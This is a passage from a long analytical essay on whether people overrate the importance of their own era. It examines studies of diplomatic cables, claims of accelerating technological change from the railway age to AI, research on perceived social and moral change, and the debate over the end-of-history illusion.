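A major negotiation might produce hundreds of cables, of which historians print only a few, so a cable counted as a false alarm may still concern a historic event. When the researchers read the model's 173 false alarms, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the model's precision from 13.5% to 55%. An automated search for text resembling the selected cables made almost no difference, so the size of the correction depends on what one accepts as a match. The researchers did not report a similar reading of the 753 false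 alarms from the officials' labels, but some of those must also concern events that historians consider important. Judged by events rather than individual cables, officials knew quite well what was going on. Of the ten cables with the highest scores in the whole archive, eight dealt with major events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty.

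According to the Office of the Historian's *About the Series*, the editors have limited space and draw not only on cables but also on presidential papers and CIA and Defense Department records, among other sources. If a White House memorandum documents a decision better than a cable does, they may leave out the cable even though the decision was historic.

When the study appeared, the historians had not yet published their volumes on the Iranian Revolution and the hostage crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Status of the Series* (2017) listed them as under declassification review in January 2017. The first part of the hostage volume came out in November 2020, more than a year after the study, and the Office of the Historian's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* (2020) listed the volume on the revolution as still under review that December. The revolution triumphed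 and the hostage crisis began in 1979, the year the researchers used for their test. A cable that officials had rightly marked as important could therefore count as a false alarm because its volume had not come out yet.

Historians had selected about one in 1,050 cables from 1973 to 1978 but only one in 1,915 from 1979, which is consistent with such a gap. Risi and Sharma do not discuss the missing volumes, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the volumes published since.

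The likelihood ratio of 43 may also overstate the officials' foresight. By law, the series must document major foreign policy decisions, and its editors note whether the president or his main advisers read a document. A cable marked for the president was more likely to reach him and play a part in a decision, which would give historians a reason to print it. The label may therefore have helped cause the selection it seemed to predict.

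### From documents to eras

Judging an era may be easier than judging a document, because a person can combine many pieces of information about an era, and errors about single events may cancel out. An official in 1979 who could not have guessed which cable about Iran historians would print could still have seen that the revolution mattered. But an era's importance also depends on more of the future, which makes Danto's problem worse. There is also no count of historic eras to compare with the 168 cables out of 321,654. The 98% and the 43 therefore don't simply carry over to claims about a whole period, including the claim that AI is about to transform the world.

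The study also compares cables only with other cables from the same seven years. If every American diplomat in 1979 had believed that 1979 was the most important year in history, they might have marked all their cables as more urgent. But if every score had risen by the same amount, the order of the cables would have stayed the same, and so would the best achievable results. The study can therefore show how well officials picked out the important events within their time, but not whether they exaggerated the importance of their time as a whole. Testing for that exaggeration would require explicit statements about how historic the moment was, from quiet decades as well as decisive ones.

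## Does every generation believe that technology is changing faster than ever?

Since the first railways, writers in one generation after another have said that the world is changing faster than ever. We can't tell from their writing how many people agreed with them. The claim can be true every time, because under growth at a constant percentage rate, each generation sees a larger absolute change than any before it.

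### Claims from the railway to AI

In his essay "De Juventute" (1860), the novelist William Makepeace Thackeray wrote that people who remembered life before the railways belonged to another world, like Noah's family after the Flood. He was describing a break with the past, without measuring it. Fifteen years later, in "Life at High Pressure", the essayist William Rathbone Greg called speed the most noticeable feature of the late nineteenth century, meaning how fast people moved and how hard they worked.

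In *The Wonderful Century* (1898), the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace credited the nineteenth century with thirteen inventions of the first rank, including the railway, the telegraph and the friction match. He counted only seven in all earlier history (the alphabet, Arabic numerals, the compass, printing, the telescope, the barometer and the steam engine), leaving out the plough and the wheel.

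The American historian Henry Adams measured technological change by the power people obtained from coal. In a 1904 chapter of his autobiography called "A Law of Acceleration", he estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He expected the trend to continue, and thought that Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes and argued that most of the goods in daily use dated from the latest one. Toffler also cited a study in which household appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight. But a product launched in 1950 could not have shown a 34-year wait by the time Toffler wrote, so the study was bound to find short waits among the newer products. The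 newer group also included the electric frying pan, which was easier to sell because people already had electricity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He wrote that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more than the entire nineteenth. He gave no unit for these comparisons, but he did measure the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This is good evidence of acceleration in computing, but little evidence of acceleration in medicine or transport.

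Recent claims mostly concern AI. In May 2025, the investor Mary Meeker and her colleagues called the pace of AI-related change "unprecedented", citing adoption figures. ChatGPT, for example, took two years to reach 365 billion annual searches, while Google took eleven. The comparison has the same weakness as Toffler's frying pan example, since ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI was progressing much faster than earlier technological revolutions, and cited how quickly models had learned to write code.

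Such quotations are easy to find, but one could also compile a list of opposite ones. In 1938, Alvin Hansen, then president of the American Economic Association, warned that growth might stagnate, partly because no new industry was taking over from the railway and the car. Kurzweil thought that people in earlier times "expected the future to be pretty much like their present". He offered no more evidence for this than others have for the view that every generation felt the opposite.

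### A new record every fifty years

People who say that change is faster than ever may mean any of three things. Absolute change is how much a quantity rises in a given time. The growth rate is that rise as a percentage of the starting level. Acceleration here means that the growth rate is increasing.

Suppose that a country's technology, measured by some index, improves by exactly 2% every year and stands at 100 in 1900.

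| Year | Level | Added in the previous 50 years | Share of the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 37 | 23 | 63% |
| 1900 | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 1950 | 269 | 169 | 63% |
| 2000 | 724 | 455 | 63% |

If the level of technology grows 2% a year, it multiplies by about 2.69 in 50 years (1.02^50), so about 63% of today's level was added in the last 50 years. At that rate, a 60-year-old in 1900 could truthfully say that most of the technology around her had appeared since she was ten, and that no earlier half-century had added so much. Her great-grandchildren could say the same in 2000. Toffler made the same kind of claim about the 800th lifetime, and with steady growth it would also have been true of the 799th.

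The records can continue even if the growth rate falls. If the rate in the example had halved to 1% in 1950, the next 50 years would still have added about 174 points, slightly more than the 169 added in the previous 50.

Adams's law of acceleration also describes steady growth. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by about 7% every year. As Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 essay, exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

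Kurzweil claimed more than this, because he thought the growth rate was rising as well. Even his simpler rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, implies that each decade brings roughly as much progress as all of earlier history. In *Reinventing humanity*, he used this rule to equate the whole twentieth century's achievements with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He expected the world to make another 20 years' worth by 2014 and the same again by 2021.

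Kurzweil's claim that technology would change as much between 2000 and 2014 as in the whole twentieth century is hard to defend, although there is no agreed unit for measuring such change. Those 14 years brought the smartphone, social media and cheap genome sequencing, while the previous hundred brought the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer. Computing power may well have grown as Kurzweil expected, but technology as a whole changed less than it had in the twentieth century.

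### Has the growth rate risen?

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed American life more than the years since. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine arrived within a few decades of each other, and many of their effects, such as the replacement of horses by motor vehicles in cities, could happen only once.

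Gordon's figures for the United States support him. Output per hour of work grew by 1.79% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. He also estimated total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra education and equipment cannot explain, which economists often treat as a rough measure of innovation. It grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.65% afterwards, despite a revival between 1994 and 2004.

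By the same figures, if output per hour was 100 in 1920, it was about 400 in 1970 and a little over 800 in 2014. It rose by about 400 points in the later period, compared with 300 in the earlier one, although the later period was six years shorter and had a much lower growth rate. An American in 2014 who said that the economy had never changed so much could have been right if they meant the amount of growth, but not if they meant the rate.

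Growth has picked up somewhat since. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and by roughly 2% a year between 2019 and 2025. The later rate is close to the average since 1947 and below Gordon's figure for 1920 to 1970, though the Bureau's data and Gordon's cover different parts of the economy.

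Productivity is an imperfect measure of how much life changes. It captures little of the value of a free online encyclopaedia, but it also missed much of the value of clean water and antibiotics, so these omissions don't clearly favour either period. Other evidence supports the same conclusion as Gordon's. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, aeroplanes, plastics, computers and most vaccines, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by about 80%. Hoover's figures on the spread of cars and radios through American homes in the 1920s are also consistent with this.

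Some generations were therefore right that change was faster than ever. Growth was close to zero for most of history, then rose in the industrialising countries during the nineteenth century and again in the twentieth. Greg and Adams were probably right even about the growth rate, but Toffler published almost exactly when American productivity growth began to slow.

The historian David Edgerton objects to dating change by inventions at all. His book *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues that histories of technology pay too much attention to when things first appeared and too little to what people used. The German army took hundreds of thousands of horses into the Soviet Union in 1941, in a war that people remember for tanks and rockets. Factories made about as many bicycles as cars in 1950, but more than twice as many bicycles as cars by 2000. Similarly, in Hoover's table, only 60% of American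 households had an indoor toilet in 1940, so much of the effect of a very old invention was still to come.

Edgerton's argument weakens the idea that a burst of new inventions quickly changes daily life. It is also a reason not to dismiss new inventions early. If technologies have most of their effect decades after they appear, people judging their own time will see only a small part of what its inventions eventually do.

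### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for general acceleration is a chart in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer, with years before the present on one axis and years until the next milestone on the other. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is ten times the last. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

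The physicist Theodore Modis published the underlying data in 2002. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) recounts how he drew on thirteen sources to define 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them clusters of events. He has since become one of the sharpest critics of Kurzweil's use of them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis admits that he wanted independent lists and largely failed to get them. One list came without dates, which he supplied himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment. The astronomer Carl Sagan's list was the only one that came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil then added the average of the earlier lists as if it were another source.

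A more basic problem is that people who make such lists remember recent events in more detail. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (deepfreeze9, 2006) points out that someone in 1600 would have named many momentous events of the previous century, but a modern author might reduce them to "the Reformation". The same author would still list radio, television, powered flight and the transistor separately.

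The post also shows that this habit can produce Kurzweil's straight line without any real acceleration. Suppose a list maker wants to cover a very long period, including the recent past, and chooses events from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, each nine times the age of the more recent event. They shrink steadily towards the present because of how the list maker spaced the events. This may explain the chart, but the post doesn't prove that it does. Its author thinks part of the pattern in recent millennia is real, since a larger population should make more discoveries.

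In his 1898 list, Wallace placed almost two-thirds of the great inventions of all time in the previous hundred years. If milestones crowd together only because history sped up in the twentieth century, a Victorian's list should contain few recent inventions. One list by an enthusiast for his own century is weak evidence, and the nineteenth century really was inventive, but a modern author would be unlikely to rank the friction match above the wheel.

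In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), journalist Kevin Drum observed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Another journalist, Kevin Kelly, argued in The Technium that any chart of this type makes the explosion appear to be "just about now", whatever year its author draws it.

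Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that he had used it only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right that a scale counting years back from the present cannot run into the future. But his reply doesn't answer the objection about how people choose events, which also applies to the past. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil told Kelly that by "singularity" he meant a horizon beyond which it is hard to see, not a point of infinite speed.

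Other researchers treat the pattern as real. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* analyses the milestones as a hyperbolic curve, in which the gaps between them shrink towards zero at a fixed date. In principle, researchers could distinguish this from bias by testing whether the gaps are proportional to the time before that date or to the time before the list was made. The two times are practically the same for an event a million years ago, so only the most recent milestones can separate the two explanations, and list makers are most likely to overrate those.

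One version of the claim has now been tested. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that if the exponential pattern continued, the year 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century. That did not happen, and Modis had expected the pace to follow an S-curve and soon slow down, but his own forecasts of slowing have a mixed record. In the same chapter, he predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at about a third of the population within ten years, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the whole world was online.

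Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches an era claim of its own. He grouped 128 events since the domestication of fire into 14 milestones, the latest being the emergence of AI in 2023. He treats all 14 as equally important and defines the complexity that each one added as that importance divided by the time until the next:

added complexity = importance / time to next milestone

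If the list makers named too many recent events, this formula makes that bias look like rising complexity. The curve peaks "around our times", within the lives of the baby boomers. Kurzweil and Modis used overlapping lists to predict opposite futures, and both concluded that people now alive live at an exceptional time in history.

### Do people exaggerate social change?

Experiments can test perceptions of change more directly than quotations can, at least for subjects with a long polling record. For *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (2022), Mastroianni and Dana collected 51 questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least ten years apart, on subjects such as gun control, abortion and women in politics. Each of the 943 people in a nationally representative sample saw 20 of the questions and estimated how Americans had answered in the earliest and latest polls.

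*You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni's account of the work in Experimental History, reports that the average estimate was significantly wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. Participants overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they thought support for banning assault weapons had risen from 48% to 58%, when it had fallen from 58% to 48%. Older people did no better than younger ones, even about decades they had lived through. In a second study, participants overestimated change most on questions they associated with liberal or conservative politics, which suggests that they were relying on a stereotype of a very conservative past and a liberal present.

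In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) objected that this standard required people to be as precise as pollsters. They reanalysed the data along with two similar studies, for a total of 2,236 people. The correlation between perceived and actual change was about 0.71 in each study, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, 70% of the participants who thought an attitude had changed got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People tended to underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage.

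Both teams can be right, because the correlation would have been a perfect 1 even if everyone had guessed exactly twice the true change on every question. People seem to know fairly well which attitudes have changed most, while often exaggerating the change. The exaggeration matters more for claims about an era, because a person who overestimates most changes will think the period was more turbulent than it was. However, the study was about attitudes, and people may judge technology more accurately because they can see and handle it.

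People also misjudge change by assuming that it began with them. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) draws on 177 survey questions about whether morality had changed, answered by 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said it had declined, and the share who said so did not change significantly over those 70 years. The result was almost the same on similar questions in 59 other countries.

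In another study, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.05 for 40 years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for 20 years before it, and 5.13 for the year of birth. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021. Older people reported more total decline only because they had lived longer. They saw about as much decline per year as young people did.

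Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether morality had declined by examining 107 survey questions about people's current behaviour and values, which about 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. Consistent with this, participants thought that the people they knew personally had improved.

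Two replies question parts of this evidence. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) notes that the 177 items include more than 70 different questions, and a changing mix of questions could hide a trend. Answers to one often-repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, became clearly more negative over time, while answers to another showed no clear trend. Belief in moral decline has been common for 70 years, but it may have been less constant than the pooled figures suggest.

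In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten doubts that the study shows morality has been stable. Most of its evidence on current behaviour covers only about 2000 to 2015. He also suspected that "variance explained" makes real changes look tiny, and a calculation supports this. The share of Americans who thought most people trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years. Because individual answers to a yes-or-no question vary so much, even a steady fall of that size explains only about 0.8% of the variance. An average below 0.3% could therefore include changes that most people would consider important.

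Alexander proposes that each generation learns the moral standards of its youth and then watches society move away from them. Someone who grew up in the 1940s and valued churchgoing and chastity would be right that Americans had become less moral by those standards. This would also explain why the decline seems to people to begin around the time they were born. The proposal fits less well with the ratings of kindness and honesty, which people of all ages value, though they may disagree about what counts as kind.

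## What does the end-of-history illusion show?

The end-of-history illusion is the tendency to expect less personal change in the future than one reports having undergone in the past. Bellemare and others have taken it as evidence of chronocentrism. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named it in *The End of History Illusion*, and wrote that people seem to regard the present as a "watershed moment" at which they have finally become who they will remain. There is fair evidence that people underestimate how much they will change, though researchers dispute the size of the error. Nobody seems to have tested whether the illusion extends to whole societies. If it does, people expect too little upheaval, whereas critics of chronocentrism usually complain that they expect too much.

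### Comparing people ten years apart

Personality tends to settle with age, so a 40-year-old who expects to change less by 50 than she has since 30 may simply be right. To allow for this, Quoidbach and his colleagues compared 18-year-olds predicting the next ten years with 28-year-olds looking back on the last ten, then 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds, and so on up to ages 58 and 68. Both groups in each pair were describing the same span of ages, so if people could foresee how much they would change, the two groups should have given similar answers.

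In the first study, 7,519 adults answered a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. They then answered it again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers measured change as the size of the gap between the two sets of answers, ignoring its direction. People predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten, and the shortfall was about as large for older participants as for younger ones.

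In the second study, the researchers asked 2,717 people about ten basic values, such as security and success, and found the same pattern. In the third, they asked 7,130 people about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the name of their best friend. They chose these questions because people should remember such facts well. If many people recall having a different best friend ten years ago, but most expect to keep their current one, bad memory is an unlikely explanation. In both studies the gap was smaller among older people but still present among those aged 50 and over.

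A last experiment, with 170 people, tested whether the illusion costs people money. Some participants named their current favourite band and said the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80. The result is striking because people usually pay less for something they have to wait ten years for.

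But Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the groups also differed in what they knew, because people looking back knew how their old favourites had turned out. The band might have made poor albums since, or the person might already have seen it several times. Someone can pay more for a band that may still improve without assuming that their own taste will never change.

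Apart from the concert group, the participants volunteered through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women. The pattern held for men and women separately. But people who volunteer on such a website may be unusually interested in improving themselves, and so may report more past change than most people would.

### Remembered change and measured change

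People looking back may exaggerate how much they have changed, which could explain the gap between predicted and reported change. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. Because MIDUS used a different questionnaire, the researchers compared correlations between two sets of answers, where a higher correlation means less change.

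| Change over about ten years | Correlation between the two sets of answers |
|---|---|
| Actual (MIDUS) | 0.52 |
| Remembered | 0.51 |
| Predicted | 0.65 |

Remembered change was almost the same as actual change, while predicted change was clearly smaller. Quoidbach and his colleagues concluded that the error was at least partly in the predictions. Jarrett was not convinced, because the study compared French television viewers with a different group who had answered different questions.

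Random error is a further problem, because people who answer a personality questionnaire twice will give somewhat different answers even if they haven't changed. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, gave a five-item questionnaire to 215 people twice, two weeks apart, and the answers correlated at only about 0.80. For a ten-item version, the correlation was 0.92. The MIDUS participants answered years apart, so their 0.52 includes this kind of error, whereas the French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting, with the first still fresh in their minds.

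Some of the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 is therefore probably error rather than unforeseen change, though how much is unclear from these figures. If the Americans really changed less than 0.52 suggests, then the French participants, whose recollections gave 0.51, were probably exaggerating how much they had changed.

### When a good forecast looks like an illusion

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler flaw soon after the paper appeared. The blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with an example. Suppose a man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and is sure he will change by 15 points in the next ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. He could end up at 35 or 65, so his best single guess is 50. A researcher would record that he predicted no change and then changed by 15 points, even though he had correctly predicted the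 size of the change.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. Answering doesn't require predicting the direction of change, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. But nobody can check the answers against a record, so the doubts about memory still apply. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* also reports that commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data, and that the illusion largely disappeared in the data sets that allowed a correct analysis. The post concludes that the effect, if real, is probably much smaller and more fragile than it first seemed.

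The study of preferences has a similar weakness. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of being different in ten years. "The same" is the better bet for each one, so she predicts no changes, even though she expects two on average. Participants could express some of this doubt because they answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", but the researchers then reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for clarity. According to the paper's supplement, the effect on the original scale was about a third as large (a standardised coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.19) but still statistically significant, so the two-way split does not explain all of it.

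### One survey, two conclusions

A better test is to record people's predictions and check them later. MIDUS allows this for life satisfaction, because participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three waves about nine years apart. They also rated their lives ten years earlier and the lives they expected ten years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the answers of 2,390 people, whose average age at the second wave was 55.

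They compared the second-wave predictions with the third-wave ratings and found that 35.9% of people had expected too little change, 37.7% the right amount, and 26.4% too much. They concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change. That majority, 64.1%, includes the accurate group, and adding the same group to those who expected too little gives a larger majority, 73.6%. Among people who got the amount wrong, about 58% expected too little change, as the illusion predicts.

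The original team, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that Harris and Busseri had been misled by averages. They argued that average life satisfaction can stay flat while individual people become much happier or unhappier, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper hardly changes although each lift keeps moving. When they reanalysed the survey, using 3,909 people, they found that participants' satisfaction changed significantly more than the participants had predicted.

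In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that their percentages had already described individuals. They repeated the other team's analysis on their own sample and got a similar result. People predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced an average change of 0.97. They thought the disagreement came mainly from whether to take account of the direction of change.

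A woman might rate her life at 7, expect it to reach 8, and be at 5 when the interviewers return. If only the size of the change counts, she predicted one point and experienced two, so she expected too little change. If direction also counts, she expected to gain one point but lost two, so she overestimated her improvement by three points. By this second measure, participants overestimated their improvement by 0.26 points on average. Those in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, those in their sixties were about right, and those over 70 expected too much decline.

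The illusion, as its discoverers define it, concerns the amount of change, and on that question the survey slightly favors their view. But the difference is only 0.15 points on an 11-point scale, and neither side allows for random error. Someone whose life is steady, but who wavers between answering 7 and 8, will often seem to have changed by a whole point. A little of this wavering could produce the entire difference.

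People can also misremember the past in a way that makes the illusion look larger. In the survey's second wave, participants rated their current lives at 7.98 on average and their remembered past at 7.45, but in the first wave they had rated their lives at 7.91. They remembered an improvement of about half a point when almost none had taken place, so a gap between remembered and expected change would have appeared even if their expectations had been perfectly accurate.

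### Expecting the bad changes to be over

Molouki and colleagues followed young adults over shorter periods and looked at the amount and direction of change. In their first study, they measured the personality and values of 155 college students in December 2013 and again a year later. In the second, they followed 203 graduating students from May to September 2016 and added a test of general knowledge. Participants predicted their later answers at the start and tried to recall their earlier answers at the end.

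On average, participants predicted slightly less change than they later recalled, as in the 2013 paper. Both amounts were well below the measured change, so here participants underestimated how much they had changed when they looked back. The pattern did not hold for the ten-item personality questionnaire, which was the more reliable of the two. Random error may therefore have inflated the measured change on the other tests.

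Across all the measures, errors in direction were smaller on average than errors in amount, but they are easier to interpret. The table shows the personality results from the first study, on a scale of 0 to 100. An increase counts as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people said they would welcome more of each trait.

| | Predicted change | Actual change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
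| People who declined | +3.6 | −12.3 | 15.9 |
| People who improved | +7.7 | +13.1 | 5.3 |

The two groups were almost the same size, so participants as a whole expected to improve by about 5.7 points but improved by about 0.3. Random error cannot easily explain this gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. People foresaw a good deal of change, and their main mistake was not foreseeing that some of it would be for the worse. However, most participants were in their early twenties, and a year is a short time to look for changes in character.

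A later study also found that people expect some change to continue. Participants in Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek's *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) thought that their openness to experience and their sociability had increased up to the present but would then stay the same. The gap they saw between past and future differed between traits.

### Japan and the United States

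If the illusion came from a general feature of how people think about time, it should be about equally strong everywhere. The psychologists Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans with Japanese people in two studies. The first used existing survey answers from about 5,000 middle-aged people, according to *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021). In both countries, people reported more past change in their life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they expected in the future, but the gap was larger among Americans.

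In the second study, 794 Japanese and 815 Americans described their personality now, ten years ago and as they expected it to be in ten years. Americans again showed the larger gap. They also judged their past selves more harshly, a habit that Haas and Omura link to higher self-esteem in *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*. People who felt that they knew themselves well, which was more common among Americans, expected to change less.

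Neither study measured how much people had changed. Haas and Omura also compared each person's past with their own future, so a middle-aged person who correctly expected to change less with age would seem to have the illusion. This matters less when comparing countries, unless change slows with age at different rates in each. *Personality change across the life span* found that measured traits fluctuated more over time in Japan than in the United States. If anything, the Japanese had more change to report, which suggests that the American answers partly reflect a story Americans like to tell about outgrowing a worse past.

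This fits one of two causes that Quoidbach and colleagues proposed. They suggested that people think well of their own character and like to feel that they know themselves, so they don't want to imagine becoming someone else. The other proposed cause is that people find it harder to imagine new traits than to remember old ones, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

### Beliefs about personality in general

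In the largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated the Big Five traits among the most stable. The researchers then estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

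Personality changed about as much as most of the other characteristics, and more than some. Average extraversion, for example, was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, and average conscientiousness was 0.48 higher. The public's ratings were fairly accurate overall, correlating at 0.59 with the net changes in the surveys. But the public underrated the change in all five personality traits and overrated it in most characteristics related to self-image and well-being.

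These errors are relative, because Wright and colleagues put the ratings and the measured changes on scales that both average zero. Anyone who underrates change in some characteristics must therefore overrate it in others, so the study can't show that people expect too little change in general. The researchers also did not ask about past and future change separately. Someone who thinks personality is fixed should expect little change and remember little, whereas the end-of-history illusion requires people to expect less change than they remember.

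The new study begins to answer Jarrett's 2013 question of whether people make the same mistake about others. Its participants judged the population at large and still underestimated changes in personality. According to Wright and colleagues, people usually expect others to change more than they will themselves, so the error about oneself may be larger.

### From people to eras

Jarrett also asked whether people would make this mistake about human culture in general, and some writers have assumed that they would. Bellemare (2013), in *Chronocentrism and the "End of History" Illusion*, welcomed the original study as strong evidence for what he had written about chronocentrism. *Time and the end of history illusion*, a post by the Long Now foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, compared the finding to Fukuyama's end-of-history thesis.

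The illusion resembles a belief about eras up to a point. Someone who thought that history had been turbulent until now and would be quiet from now on would be treating the present as exceptional, as a final turning point. Fukuyama's thesis is roughly like this, although he expected events to continue and thought only the contest of ideas was over. If people had the same illusion about societies, that would be a reason to distrust claims like his.

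If the end-of-history illusion extended to history, it would make people complacent, because they would expect less change in the future than in the past. An opinion piece in Independent Australia applies it this way, noting that the top rate of income tax in the United States reached 91% in the 1950s, under a Republican president. Few Americans today can imagine such a rate, and a society that thinks its current consensus is permanent will be unprepared when it shifts. The illusion would not be a reason to distrust someone who expects a great upheaval, since that person expects more change than in the past. The commentators in Bellemare's own example, who predicted famine in a world of seven billion, thought the future would be very different from the past, so an illusion of stability cannot explain their mistake.

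There is reason to doubt that the finding applies to societies at all, because individuals can change while their society as a whole does not. In MIDUS, average life satisfaction was 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94 in the three waves, while many individuals' ratings rose or fell. A participant who expected Americans as a whole to stay equally satisfied would have been right, even if she was wrong to expect the same of herself. A society can also change while its members stay the same, as when older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

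The proposed causes don't apply equally well to society either. People may resist the thought of becoming someone else because they like who they are, but many of them don't admire their society as much. Most Americans have told pollsters for 70 years that morality is declining. In *Memory & Cognition*, the psychologist Adam Putnam and his co-authors describe five experiments by Shrikanth and colleagues in which participants imagined mostly good things in their own futures and mostly bad things in their collective future. Molouki and colleagues found that people fail to foresee decline in themselves, but people apparently do expect it in their country. The difficulty of imagining new things applies to society more plausibly, since an unfamiliar institution or technology may be as hard to picture as an unfamiliar self. People may also have other reasons for expecting continuity.

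No one seems to have tested the illusion directly on societies. Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, apply it to political science and link it to polarisation, but they study how people expect their own attitudes to change. Diep (2025), in *Estimating Past Societal Shifts During COVID-19*, found that most people struggled to tell in which direction society had moved during the pandemic. Mastroianni and Dana found that Americans often exaggerate how far public attitudes have shifted. Both findings concern the past. If people overestimate past social change, they could report more past change than future change even when they predict the future correctly, and a careless researcher would mistake this for an illusion about the future.

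The method used in 2013 would not work for history. Researchers could compare 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds because many people have already lived through the years between those ages, but nobody has lived through the next ten years of history. To test predictions about history soundly, researchers would have to collect them, perhaps with poll questions like those Mastroianni and Dana used, and then wait to see how the answers changed. They would also have to ask how much people expected each answer to move in either direction. Otherwise, someone who expected a large shift but was unsure of its direction might seem to have predicted none.

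## Why might people want to live at a turning point?

Many people say that they are living in the last days, whereas they would expect a quiet future if the end-of-history illusion applied to whole societies. Scholars have suggested that such beliefs satisfy a need for a story with an ending, for a life that matters, or for relief from the fear of death. There is fair evidence that people want their lives to matter, and weaker evidence for the other two needs. Hardly anyone has tested whether any of these needs leads people to claim that their era is special. People also have strong reasons to wish that their own time were ordinary.

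### How many people expect the end

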